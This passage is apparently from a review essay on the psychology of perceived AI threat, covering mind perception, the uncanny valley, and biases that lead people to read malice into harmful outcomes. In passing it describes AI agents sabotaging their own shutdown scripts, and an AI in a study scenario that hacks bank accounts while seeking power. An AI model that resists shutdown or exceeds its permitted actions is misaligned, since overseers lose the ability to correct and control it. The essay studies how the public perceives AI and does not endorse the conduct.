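Other researchers have explained why people find AI threatening without treating AI as a group. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, start from theories of how individuals appraise danger. On these theories, people fear something when they judge that it could seriously harm them and that they have poor means of coping with it. The paper gives the example of a tiger, which is much less frightening in a zoo than in the wild.

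In one survey, 891 people in Germany answered questions about AI in lending, hiring and medicine. The questions covered AI that recognises patterns, predicts outcomes, recommends a course of action or makes the decision itself. How threatening people found AI depended on both the setting and the function. They saw little threat in an AI that recognised a disease or recommended a treatment, and more in one that chose the treatment on its own. They found medical AI less threatening overall than AI that screened job or loan applicants.

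If people simply classed AI as an outgroup, they should have found it about equally threatening in a hospital and a bank. Instead, they seem to have considered how much power the system would have over them. Group suspicion could still have raised all the ratings by the same amount, which a study of this design would not reveal, but it cannot explain the differences between the ratings.

Liang and Du (2026), in *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, surveyed 548 humanities and social science students in China, and their results can also be explained without assuming that students saw AI as a rival group. Students saw AI as more of a threat to their prospects if they felt unable to control the changes it was bringing, or doubted that learning to use it would be worth the effort. Role overload, which means having more tasks than one has time or energy for, had the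 largest total effect. Overwork leaves less time to retrain, so an overworked student who feels more at risk may well be right, even though being overworked is not evidence about AI itself. The survey was conducted at one point in time, so it cannot establish causation.

### How well the theory fits AI

Integrated threat theory is about perceived threat, and it makes the same prediction whether or not the perception is accurate. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* cites a study in Germany where people's beliefs about the proportion of immigrants predicted their attitudes towards them, but the actual proportion did not. It also cites studies where real conditions, such as a poor economy, made attitudes worse.

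The fear that machines will take jobs can be checked in a similar way, and it holds up at least in part. Gray and colleagues review studies with mixed results. In one, Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased their net number of jobs by 10%. In another, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the local share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and local wages by 0.37%. Both can be true because a firm that automates can grow at the expense of rivals that lay people off. Both studies concern industrial robots, so they provide little evidence about what current AI will do to office work. But a worker who sees a realistic threat may just be well informed, so it would be a mistake to treat a high score on that scale as a sign of prejudice.

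A more basic limitation is that the theory does not distinguish intended harm from unintended harm. It classes both an invading army and a wave of cheap imports as realistic threats because both can lead to dislike, but only the army intends harm. A high realistic-threat score for AI therefore does not show whether respondents think AI intends harm, and neither does a "yes" to a pollster who asks whether AI is a threat.

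The step from threat to dislike is also better supported than the step from dislike to a belief in hostility. *Intergroup Threats* does include negative expectations among the consequences of threat, and students in the experiment by Liu and colleagues thought the mild criticism they received was more hostile when it came from the other group. So it is plausible that people who dislike AI would also read worse intentions into what it does, but showing this would take an experiment with AI.

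*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) describes a simulated town of 25 characters run by a language model and divided into two arbitrary groups. Some characters were repeatedly told that the other group threatened their safety (a realistic threat) or their traditions (a symbolic threat). The realistic threat increased hostile acts about twice as much as the symbolic one (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). If people behave similarly, the loss of jobs should provoke more hostility towards AI than the loss of human uniqueness. This predicts how threatened people will act but leaves open what they think AI wants. The simulation may also just reproduce what people have written about conflict, since the model learned from their writing.

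A related theory of stereotypes deals more directly with motives. It sorts groups by competence and by warmth, which is roughly whether a group's intentions seem good. Groups that seem capable and cold tend to attract envy and wariness. According to Gabbiadini and colleagues, people rate AI as highly competent, but their ratings of its warmth vary. Those ratings should be consistently low if the public generally thought AI malevolent, so the variation suggests that it does not.

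AI also lacks much of what the theory says makes an outgroup threatening. Humans and AI have no history of war or oppression. Gray and colleagues mention *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*, and such films may make people wary of AI, much as memories of real conflict make human groups wary of each other. If so, the distortion comes from stories about AI and could affect people who feel no rivalry with it. Inequality also fits poorly. People currently own AI systems, retrain them and switch them off, so those who fear AI's power are mostly thinking about a future in which that has changed. Low knowledge of the outgroup fits better, although the surveys that compared people who know more and less about AI gave contradictory results.

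*Understanding Ingroup Identification and Intergroup Threat Dynamics in Multiethnic Contexts* reports that, in the meta-analysis by Riek and colleagues, people who identified strongly with their own group consistently saw more realistic and symbolic threat. For AI, the ingroup would have to be humanity, which most people rarely think of as a group they belong to, though AI might prompt them to. Kanero and colleagues cite research in which people felt more in common with human outgroups when they were thinking about robots, which is some of the better evidence that people can see machines as an outgroup. To test whether outgroup feeling drives the fear of AI, researchers could check whether people who identify strongly with humanity find AI more threatening than people who don't, even when both groups expect it to have the same abilities.

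### What an experiment on outgroup status would need

To test whether outgroup status itself makes AI seem hostile, researchers could show all participants the same record of an agent disabling its shutdown script and vary only whether the agent is on the participant's team. An arbitrary team label doesn't change how capable, autonomous or humanlike the agent seems, any of which can reasonably affect how threatening it seems. The label in the basketball study didn't isolate outgroup status in this way, because it also gave people information about what AI can now do.

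The question about motives must offer real alternatives. Participants could divide 100 points among four explanations: the agent wanted to harm its operators, it wanted to finish its work and didn't care about the operators, it misunderstood its instructions, or somebody told it to act that way. They should answer this before any questions about threat, so that a long list of dangers doesn't lead them to suspect malice. They should also rate something unrelated to motives, such as how well the agent writes. If participants rate the other team's agent worse on everything, they are expressing a general dislike and may have no particular view about its motives.

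A parallel version with a human employee in place of the AI agent would show whether the bias is specific to AI. If people are as suspicious of the other team's employee as they are of the other team's agent, then group bias affects judgements of AI in the same way it affects judgements of people. That result would not explain why people might suspect AI in general, since half the participants in this experiment would have an AI on their own side.

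To test that broader suspicion, researchers would have to make people think of all AI as one group and all humans as another, without telling them anything new about AI. They could ask some participants to write about what humans have in common and others about their home town, then give everyone the same record of the agent's behaviour. If the first group gave more points to malice, the sense of "us" against "them" would be the likely reason.

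No experiment seems to have done either of these things. Fraune assigned robots to teams at random, but measured how people treated the robots, not what people thought the robots wanted. Gabbiadini and colleagues kept the video the same, but asked about threat. Kanero and colleagues measured trust, which includes expected intentions, but compared people who had talked with a robot to people who had not.

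## Seeing minds in machines, and which minds seem threatening

People have to credit a machine with some kind of mind before they can suspect it of malice. Psychologists have found that people distinguish the ability to plan from the ability to feel. Machines that seem to feel make people uneasy, while machines that direct themselves make people slightly more likely to expect harm. This distinction matters because people usually think of hatred as a feeling, but an AI that can plan may be dangerous even if it feels nothing.

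### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, an adult woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dog, a frog, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with facial expressions and babbling. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgments, such as which character people liked more. In the survey on pain, for example, people said whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel it. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

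The researchers averaged each character's ratings on each capacity and checked which capacities had correlated ratings. If the characters that seemed most able to feel hunger also seemed most able to feel fear, one dimension might explain both ratings. A factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that can account for many correlations, found two. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others. People saw God as having a lot of agency and little experience. They saw Kismet as having some agency, though less than an adult human, and hardly any experience.

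The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. People thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), and found it more painful to imagine harming characters with more experience (0.85). People might therefore blame a robot that plans but doesn't feel, without minding much if it were harmed.

According to *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), rage and desire went mainly with experience, although both were also related to agency. Planning, which the survey defined as making plans and working toward a goal, went mainly with agency. So people seem to associate wanting something with feeling, and working toward a goal with thinking. This may be why critics such as Michael Chorost find it obvious that an AI without feelings cannot want anything. But instrumental convergence requires only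 that an AI work toward goals, which people already think a robot can do to some extent. The survey may also have exaggerated the split by defining desire as "longing or hoping for things", which sounds emotional.

Mind perception may not have exactly two dimensions. Pauketat and colleagues found three in their own data and cite other studies that found one or three. Even in the 2007 study, a single dimension could account for 88% of the variation, and the second added only 8%. So people were largely rating some characters as having more mind than others.

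### What makes people see a mind

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out the standard theory of why people attribute human traits to nonhuman things in *On seeing human* (2007). People do this more when something brings humans to mind, when they need to explain or predict its behaviour, and when they want company.

Machines can bring humans to mind by looking human. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a review of research on robots, adds that voice, gestures and seeming to belong to the perceiver's own group can do the same. The group finding complicates the idea that people see AI as hostile because they class it as an outgroup. If people see more of a human mind in a robot from their own group, they may see less of one in an outsider, and so have less reason to think it hostile, since hostility requires a mind.

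The need to predict is a more likely reason people would see a mind in a threatening machine. In the Chicago Booth article *Are you looking at me*, Epley points out that drivers don't think about a car's mind when it starts, but when it fails to start they give it one and get angry at it. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes several experiments that support this. People watching marbles moved by a magnet were more likely to describe the marbles as having intentions if they did not control the magnet. The more often people's computers broke down, the more they thought the computers had minds. Participants paid to predict what a robot in a video would do saw it as more humanlike than participants who were not paid.

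The payment distorted people's judgments, because it would have had the same effect whether or not the robot had a mind. People who deal with AI are in a similar position to the paid participants, because AI systems can be hard to predict and a lot may depend on predicting them. AI systems also talk like people. Both things should encourage people to see minds in them, whether or not they have any. Seeing minds in them might still be useful. Waytz and his colleagues found that people felt they understood a puppy, a robot or an alarm clock better after writing about it in human terms, but nobody checked whether they could predict its behaviour any better.

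People can also see a mind in something without seeing it as hostile. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) asked Americans to imagine working for a government agency that had either to predict an enemy country's next actions or to form an alliance with it. In one experiment, 224 people divided $100 million between task forces that would investigate the country's mental capacities. Those who had to predict its actions spent $66 million on agency, the capacity to plan and act on purpose, compared with $60 million among those who wanted an alliance. Both groups gave agency more weight than experience, the capacity to feel, but those seeking an alliance gave experience more weight than the other group did.

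The last experiment, on Iran, came closer to measuring beliefs about motives. Participants first suggested ways for the United States either to outsmart Iran or to cooperate with it. They then rated Iran's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, averaging 2.58 in the outsmart group and 3.23 in the cooperate group. The two groups rated Iran's agency about the same. The researchers told neither group anything about Iran, so the task itself seems to have changed how much people trusted the country. There was no neutral group, so planning to outsmart Iran may have reduced trust, planning to cooperate may have increased it, or both.

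A similar distortion could affect people whose job is to anticipate what an AI might do wrong. They have good reason to focus on its plans, but treating it as an opponent might make them trust it less than the evidence warrants. An engineer who spends their time trying to make an AI helpful might trust it too much. Waytz and Young studied only attitudes to countries, so this is a guess.

### An AI that wants to keep running

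Resistance to shutdown is the standard example in arguments about dangerous AI, and it may also make AI seem to have a mind. *How AI's Self-Prolongation Influences People's Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind* (Vuong, La and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers that 266 Americans gave in 2018 about an AI they had dealt with. The more strongly people agreed that the AI "seeks continued functioning", the more strongly they agreed that it had a mind of its own.

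The link seemed stronger among people who were more used to dealing with AI. In the paper's estimates, among the respondents most familiar with AI, each extra point of agreement that the AI sought to keep running went with about half a point more agreement that it had a mind. Among the least familiar, the figure was a little over a quarter of a point. But the statistical model did not account for the possibility that people familiar with AI see more mind in it in general, which could produce the same pattern.

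The paper's title says that one belief influences the other, but a survey taken at one time cannot show this. People may have decided that an AI had a mind because it seemed to want to survive, or they may have thought it had a mind and assumed that anything with a mind wants to survive. The original researchers had also asked for encounters in which an AI did something mindlike, such as surprising the person or expressing a desire, so the respondents were not typical users.

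If people infer a mind from self-preservation, they could misread reports of AI systems that sabotage their own shutdown. An AI can do this just to finish a list of maths problems, but a reader who sees it as a sign of a will to live may also imagine fear or resentment. The study didn't measure whether people attribute either emotion, so it cannot show whether they make that further inference.

### Why feeling machines are unnerving

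The roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and suddenly become disturbing. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. Most explanations concern appearance, such as odd facial features. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed instead that humanlike robots disturb people because a humanlike face makes them think the robot can feel. Researchers sometimes call this the uncanny valley of mind.

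In their first experiment, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a twelve-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw only the wiring at the back of its head and body. On a scale from 1 to 5, average unease was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring, so neither was very alarming. People who saw the face thought Kaspar was more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning.

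Their second experiment removed the face. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer, described to some as just very powerful, to others as able to plan ahead and act independently, and to the rest as able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions. The feeling computer scored 3.27 for unease, while the planning computer scored 1.36, barely more than the ordinary one at 1.22. In a third experiment, people were more unnerved by a man who could not feel than by a man who could not plan.

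Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and are disturbed when either expectation fails. One of their own results fits this poorly. They asked 28 other people how well various mental terms describe typical humans and computers, and computers fell short of humans by about as much on agency as on experience. If a broken expectation were enough to unnerve people, a computer that could plan should have unnerved them too. Gray and Wegner suggest that people's deeper, emotional expectation is about feeling, whatever they report when asked. Familiarity may also explain some of the difference, since many machines already carry out complicated tasks by themselves.

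Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (2020), found much the same order in online experiments that described a new generation of robots to participants. Robots that could feel were eerier than robots that could plan and control themselves. But planning robots were eerier than robots that were mere tools, so agency was more unsettling than the supercomputer experiment suggested. The differences shrank when the robots were meant for nursing, where people may find a machine with feelings more appropriate.

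The theory has critics. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) summarises an analysis by Karl MacDorman that compared the results of earlier experiments. Telling people that a machine could feel made it eerier when they had only a description of it, but the effect was negligible when they could also see it. Appearance often mattered more than perceived feelings, though MacDorman accepted that perceived feelings could still matter for AI without a body, which is most of the AI people now use. An earlier review of 72 studies, *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022), noted that researchers had not agreed on a theory of the uncanny valley or on how to study it.

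Jang and colleagues' own experiment suggests that how people respond to an AI's apparent feelings depends on how human it looks. They had 193 university students talk to a scripted AI counsellor that revealed nothing about itself, a little, or deep emotions. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it revealed a little, and less close if it revealed deep emotions. When it looked human, they generally felt closer the more it revealed. A machine's claim to have feelings may therefore put people off mainly when nothing else about it seems human.

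### Eerie machines and dangerous ones

None of these studies of eeriness shows that people expected the machine to hurt them. Gray and Wegner asked people how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt. People can find a wax figure creepy without expecting it to attack, and a passenger may feel comfortable in a self-driving car that is about to crash. The supercomputer that planned and acted independently hardly unnerved anyone, but it is the one that someone worried about instrumental convergence would want to monitor.

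In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of mechanical, humanoid and android robots and asked how far the robots blurred the line between humans and machines, and how much damage they might do to humans and human identity. People expected more damage from robots that looked more human, apparently because those robots blurred the line more. This agrees with the earlier finding that a capable android seemed more threatening than a capable humanoid. But a robot could damage human identity just by imitating humans too well, so these ratings don't show whether people thought the robots meant any harm.

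### The Corion experiments

Pauketat and colleagues tested whether people expect more harm from AI after reading about a machine that directs itself or one that feels. They ran three pilot studies with 374 people to learn what people understand by autonomy and sentience. Participants associated autonomy with independence, free will and choosing one's own goals. They associated sentience mostly with emotions, pain and pleasure, but also with self-awareness and free will, so the two ideas overlapped.

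The team then ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, a smart assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, and Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations. In the version without autonomy, Corion stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the insentient one felt nothing. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The last two varied both, so Corion could be autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

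Participants rated how harmful AI is on a seven-point scale, using statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". They also said whether they supported bans on certain advanced technologies.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy and perceived harm | Sentience and perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Increase (*d* = 0.28) | Not varied | No clear change |
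| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Increase (*d* = 0.32) | Higher with sentience |
| 3 | 741 | Increase (partial η² = 0.01) | No clear change | Lower with sentience |
| 4 | 1,451 | Increase (partial η² = 0.003) | No clear change | No clear change |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. In the first experiment, a *d* of 0.28 amounted to about half a point on the seven-point scale. Partial eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in ratings that autonomy accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to sentience. In the largest experiment this was 0.3%, equivalent to a *d* of only about 0.1. The descriptions greatly changed how autonomous the AI seemed, but barely affected how harmful people thought AI was in general. In the first experiment, participants rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 and the other Corion's at 12.

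Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. The result only just reached statistical significance in the largest experiment (*p* = 0.043), but the evidence was somewhat stronger in the first (*p* = 0.025) and third (*p* = 0.001).

Sentience increased perceived harm only in the second experiment, when participants were told nothing about Corion's autonomy. They still rated the sentient Corion's autonomy 37 points higher than the insentient one's. When the later experiments specified whether Corion was autonomous, sentience made no clear difference to perceived harm. So the sentient Corion may have seemed threatening in the second experiment because participants assumed it would act on its own. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news about AI may have mattered too, because ChatGPT came out before the third experiment.

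### Why people might be right to react to autonomy

Wariness of an AI that chooses its own goals is not necessarily a bias, because the technical argument that AI could be dangerous without being hostile also treats that ability as relevant. People could still be too wary or not wary enough. Corion, an imaginary assistant that would rather read about the wind, is poor evidence about AI in general, but participants who thought it was a real product had reason to believe that such products exist.

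In the first experiment, the autonomous Corion also made people more likely to agree that AI deserves respect and fair treatment, and this effect (*d* = 0.44) was larger than the increase in perceived harm. Sentience mostly had the same effect on moral concern. If autonomy had made people see AI as an enemy group, they should have become less concerned about treating it fairly. Instead, they seem to have begun taking AI seriously as something that could both do damage and be mistreated.

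Autonomy never increased support for bans, but this doesn't show that people thought autonomous AI was safe. The questions asked about banning technologies such as AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI, which a self-directed office assistant gives no reason to ban. Any effect would also have been hard to detect. People who saw more harm in AI tended to favour bans, with correlations of about 0.5, so a small increase in perceived harm would lead to an even smaller increase in support for bans.

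Like most polls, the harm scale did not measure whether people thought AI would want to harm anyone. The sentience results provide some indirect evidence about malice. The sentient Corion could feel irritated, and participants in the second experiment also read that its boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home. If people mainly feared a machine with a grudge, a Corion with feelings should have worried them more than one without, but in the two largest experiments it did not. Perhaps some participants thought that an AI with feelings would be more vengeful and others that it would be kinder, and the two reactions cancelled out. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask what people thought Corion wanted.

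## Reading bad intentions into bad outcomes

People can see a mind in a machine without thinking that it means them harm. To suspect malice, they have to infer what the machine wanted from what it did. Suppose a hospital's patient records vanish overnight. Someone who blames a malicious AI believes that an agent was involved and not just a failed disk, that the agent deleted the records on purpose, and that it wanted the hospital to suffer. Psychologists have found that bad outcomes push people towards all three beliefs, but the evidence is weakest for the third, which the hostile-motive claim depends on.

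### Suspecting that someone is behind it

Negative agency bias is the tendency to suspect an agent behind bad outcomes more than behind good or neutral ones. Morewedge (2009), in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, tested for it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Participants more often believed that a human, not a computer, had made the offer when it was unusually bad than when it was unusually good. This happened even when the human partners had no money at stake, and so could not gain from a stingy offer. In other experiments, participants who knew that a gamble was equally likely to win or lose were still more likely to suspect that another person had influenced it when they lost.

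These participants did not attribute bad intentions to the computer, so a bad offer made them think they were not dealing with one. People who now regard AI systems as agents might suspect the machine of bad intentions too, but the experiment can't show that they do.

In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, Hamlin and Baron (2014) looked for the same bias in 40 six-month-olds. Each baby watched a horse puppet struggle to open a box with a toy inside. A mechanical claw then either helped lift the lid or pushed it shut. Next, the claw repeatedly reached for one of two toys, a ball or a bear, and then the experimenters swapped the toys. Babies tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so a baby who thought the claw wanted the ball should look longer when it reached for the bear than when it took a new route to the ball.

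Of the 20 babies who had seen the claw shut the box, 16 looked longer when it changed toys, compared with 9 of the 20 who had seen it help. When the experimenters replaced the horse with another claw, so that no animal was helped or hindered, the numbers were 11 and 9.

These results are fragile. The researchers added four babies to each group after a preliminary analysis, which makes a false positive more likely, and the comparison between the two experiments was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The results also show only that the babies thought the claw had a goal, getting a bear, and not that they thought it was malicious.

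### Side effects that look intentional

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who learns that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he cares only about profit, not the environment, and goes ahead. According to In-Mind's *CEO's, morality, and minds*, 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the programme helped the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally, a difference known as the Knobe effect. The samples were small, with 78 people for the chairman story and 42 for a second story about a lieutenant and his soldiers, but *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap for the second story, 77% to 30%.

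The chairman closely resembles the AI in the danger-without-hostility claim. He has a goal, knows that pursuing it will do damage, and doesn't care. Most people call this intentional harm, and they may well be using the word correctly. So when people say an AI would harm humans intentionally, they may mean only that it would do so knowingly.

Some people may go further and conclude that the AI would want the harm. *The worst-motive fallacy*, a 2020 paper by two philosophers, cites a study by Pettit and Knobe in which people were also more likely to think that an agent *desired* a side effect if it was bad. If people respond to AI the same way, listeners may imagine a hostile AI when a researcher describes an indifferent one.

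Psychologists disagree about what causes the Knobe effect. A popular explanation is that people blame the chairman and the blame then affects how they judge his intentions, but according to In-Mind, none of the studies cited for this explanation checked whether people decide on blame first. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes work by Uttich and Lombrozo, who think the effect depends on whether the chairman breaks a norm, moral or otherwise. That would make the effect partly reasonable, because breaking a norm reveals more about a person's priorities than following one.

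In-Mind favors a third explanation, that people need less evidence to see intent behind a bad outcome. If you mistake deliberate harm for an accident, the person may hurt you again, but if you wrongly suspect them, you may only lose a friend. Needing less evidence could help people stay safe, but it is a poor way to find out what someone intended, because suspicion rises with the stakes rather than the evidence. Few stakes are higher than human extinction, so if this explanation is right, people should be very quick to see intent in a dangerous AI.

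### Choosing the worst motive

An agent often has several possible motives, as in the earlier example of an AI that disables its shutdown script. Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020), in *The worst-motive fallacy*, tested whether people assume that the worst motive is the main one. They gave each of 323 people one of four stories. In one, a politician has two reasons to hire an engineer. He needs work, and she wants him to send her opponent's supporters misleading messages about when to vote. He refuses to send them. She can now hire him for honest work or hire a hacker to mislead the voters. Participants predicted which she would choose.

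The worse that participants rated the bad motive relative to the good one, the more they expected the characters to act on the bad motive. They also expected the characters to behave worse than they themselves would.

In a preregistered replication with 967 people and twelve stories, the main result held for the original four stories but not for the eight new ones. Walmsley and O'Madagain point out that participants rated the good motives in the new stories as more extreme than the bad ones, which could have hidden the bias. But they came up with this explanation after seeing the data, and they had excluded 41% of responses. The expectation that others would behave worse than oneself did replicate.

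Participants also may not have been making a mistake. Another character plans to buy his neighbour a present and, on the same trip, beat and rob a pensioner. Anyone who plans such a robbery is probably quite a bad person and may well go through with it.

Readers of these stories also learn that the character has a bad motive, whereas people disagree about whether AI would have one at all. Walmsley and O'Madagain suggest the bias might be stronger towards outgroups, which would connect it directly to the outgroup explanation of AI fears, but they didn't test this.

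### Harms that haven't happened yet

Most fears about AI concern the future. Burns, Caruso and Bartels (2012) found in *Predicting Premeditation* that people see the same act as more intentional if it is going to happen than if it already has. They asked 472 people to imagine a game in which a stranger chose a fair die and rolled it, either yesterday or tomorrow. The number rolled determined how much money each player received. Participants rated how much the stranger was trying to roll that number.

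Nobody can control a fair die, but people rated a future roll as more intentional than a past one. Timing accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while whether the number was bad for the participant accounted for 23%. The difference between past and future was clear only for bad rolls, although the experiment did not establish that it was larger for bad rolls than for good ones.

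The other two experiments used more realistic cases. In one, Americans surveyed shortly before the tax deadline thought a larger share of tax misreporters acted deliberately than those surveyed shortly after it did (*d* = 0.23). In the other, 119 readers judged a story about an elderly woman who gives her husband the wrong medicine and kills him. They saw more intent when the death was set next month than when it was set last month (*d* = 0.38). Readers also felt worse about the future death, which may partly explain the difference.

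Burns and colleagues suggest that people may also know less about the circumstances of a future act than of a past one, so intentions become the easiest explanation. This would apply strongly to advanced AI, because nobody knows what instructions, faults or pressures will shape its behaviour. People might then see more malice in an AI that is forecast to shut down a power grid than in one that already has. But the experiments involved only human actors, and nobody seems to have run them with AI.

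### Looking for a culprit

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, propose that people understand wrongdoing through a mental template of two minds, an agent who intends harm and a victim who suffers it. When people notice only one, they tend to infer the other, so suffering without an obvious cause should make them look for someone who intended it. The paper gives the example of a pig in medieval France that was found near a dead child, tried in court and hanged.

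An AI catastrophe would have a vast number of victims. If the template is right, people will find it incomplete to explain those deaths by a machine's indifference, and they may imagine a villain who intended them.

The main objection is that people condemn acts with no victim. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people still called sex between siblings wrong when both enjoyed it and used protection, even though they couldn't explain why. Gray and colleagues reply that people may sense harm even when a story rules it out, much as a visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may be terrified while knowing it is safe. They also report that people named victims for supposedly victimless wrongs, such as disloyalty and impurity.

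Their reply makes the theory hard to refute, because it no longer counts against the theory when people say they see no harm. But even if Haidt is right that some wrongs seem victimless, people might still look for a culprit whenever they see a victim. A bigger problem with applying the theory to AI is that people could blame a human instead. Gray and colleagues say that people often blame nonhuman agents when they can't blame a human, and an AI system always has developers.

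### Guilty minds in machines

Stuart and Kneer (*Guilty Artificial Minds*, 2021) directly tested whether people read bad intentions into an AI's harmful act. They gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with AI, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The outcome also varied: either rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody got ill, or a dry season left many people with serious health problems.

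Participants rated how much they agreed that Jarvis "wanted to pollute the groundwater". They agreed more when Jarvis knew about the pollution, as the Knobe effect would suggest, but average agreement stayed below the middle of the scale. Agreement did not differ significantly between the robot, the human and the company, or between the harmful and harmless outcomes. People seem to have thought that the robot, like the human, knew what it was doing but mostly didn't want the harm.

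When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company. When the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a responsible human, which can shift blame away from the machine.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story closer to current worries, in which a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

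A second experiment varied which decisions the user made and which the AI made. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, blame averaged 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. When the AI chose on its own to hack the accounts to carry out an innocent request, blame for the AI averaged 74. When the AI sought power and decided on its own to get money as a means to it, blame for the AI averaged 73. People blamed the AI much more when it chose a harmful method, but no more when it was also seeking power.

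A strong suspicion of AI should also make people judge it more harshly than a human who does the same thing, but Carro and Lagnado found that participants blamed the AI less. When the roles were swapped, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack banks, participants' blame of the human averaged about 94. But the study didn't ask participants what they thought the AI wanted, and they may have blamed it less because they thought it had less freedom to choose.

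Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found that when people explained their judgments, they more often described AIs than humans as programmed, and so as not intending the wrong. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, found that people attributed intent to AIs to a moderate degree, and more so when they saw more of a mind in the AI. As AI systems come to seem more like agents, the excuse that they were only following a program may persuade fewer people.

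### From potato fields to takeover

No experiment described here shows that these biases cause people to believe in hostile AI. The studies of negative agency bias, the worst-motive fallacy and future acts did not cover advanced AI, and the studies of AI concerned polluted water, stolen money and similar wrongs. Researchers don't seem to have checked whether people who readily see intent behind a lost gamble are also more likely to expect AI to turn on humanity. They also don't seem to have described AI catastrophes of different sizes and asked people what the AI wanted.

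The biases lead people to see an intention behind a harm. Even if they carry over to AI, they could explain why someone who already expects an AI catastrophe imagines a malicious AI behind it, but not why that person expects a catastrophe. Once someone imagines a malicious AI, though, they may think a catastrophe more likely.

### One headline, word by word

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to manage its network. During a heatwave, engineers tell the agent to keep a district supplied, but it also has a standing instruction to stop equipment from burning out. The agent gives the standing instruction priority and disconnects the district. A newspaper runs the headline "Rogue AI defies engineers and cuts power to 40,000 homes".

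"Rogue" invites readers to infer malice, because it suggests that the agent has a bad character and has turned against its own side. "Defies" suggests that the agent was resisting the engineers' authority, when all anyone knows is that it put another instruction first. "Cuts power" describes what the agent did without implying a motive. "40,000 homes" gives the size of the harm, which readers need to know even though it may make them look for a culprit.

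Such wording may have only modest effects. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students one of two accounts of a chatbot whose dangerous medical advice put people in hospital. In the first, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" a home cure, while in the second it "generated" the recommendation. On average, students rated the chatbot's responsibility almost the same, at 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100. A more detailed analysis found that the first account made students with little experience of AI hold the chatbot more responsible. But in that account, the chatbot also "tried to provide accurate, tailored medical advice", so writers can describe an AI as an agent and make it sound well-meaning.

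A fairer headline would be "AI cuts power to 40,000 homes to protect equipment". Many readers would still say, correctly, that the agent cut the power intentionally, but they would have no reason to think it wanted people to suffer. "Computer fault leaves 40,000 homes without power" sounds even more innocent, but it would hide that the agent had overridden its engineers.

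## Dehumanization research and the image of the cold machine

Calling someone a robot is an insult because it suggests that they are cold and unfeeling. Psychologists study such comparisons as a form of dehumanization, which means seeing people as less than fully human. Their research might help explain hostility towards AI, but it does not easily explain why someone would expect AI to plot against humanity. People who dehumanize others are thought to see less of a mind in them, whereas anyone who expects AI to plot must think it has enough of a mind to do so.

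### Animals and machines

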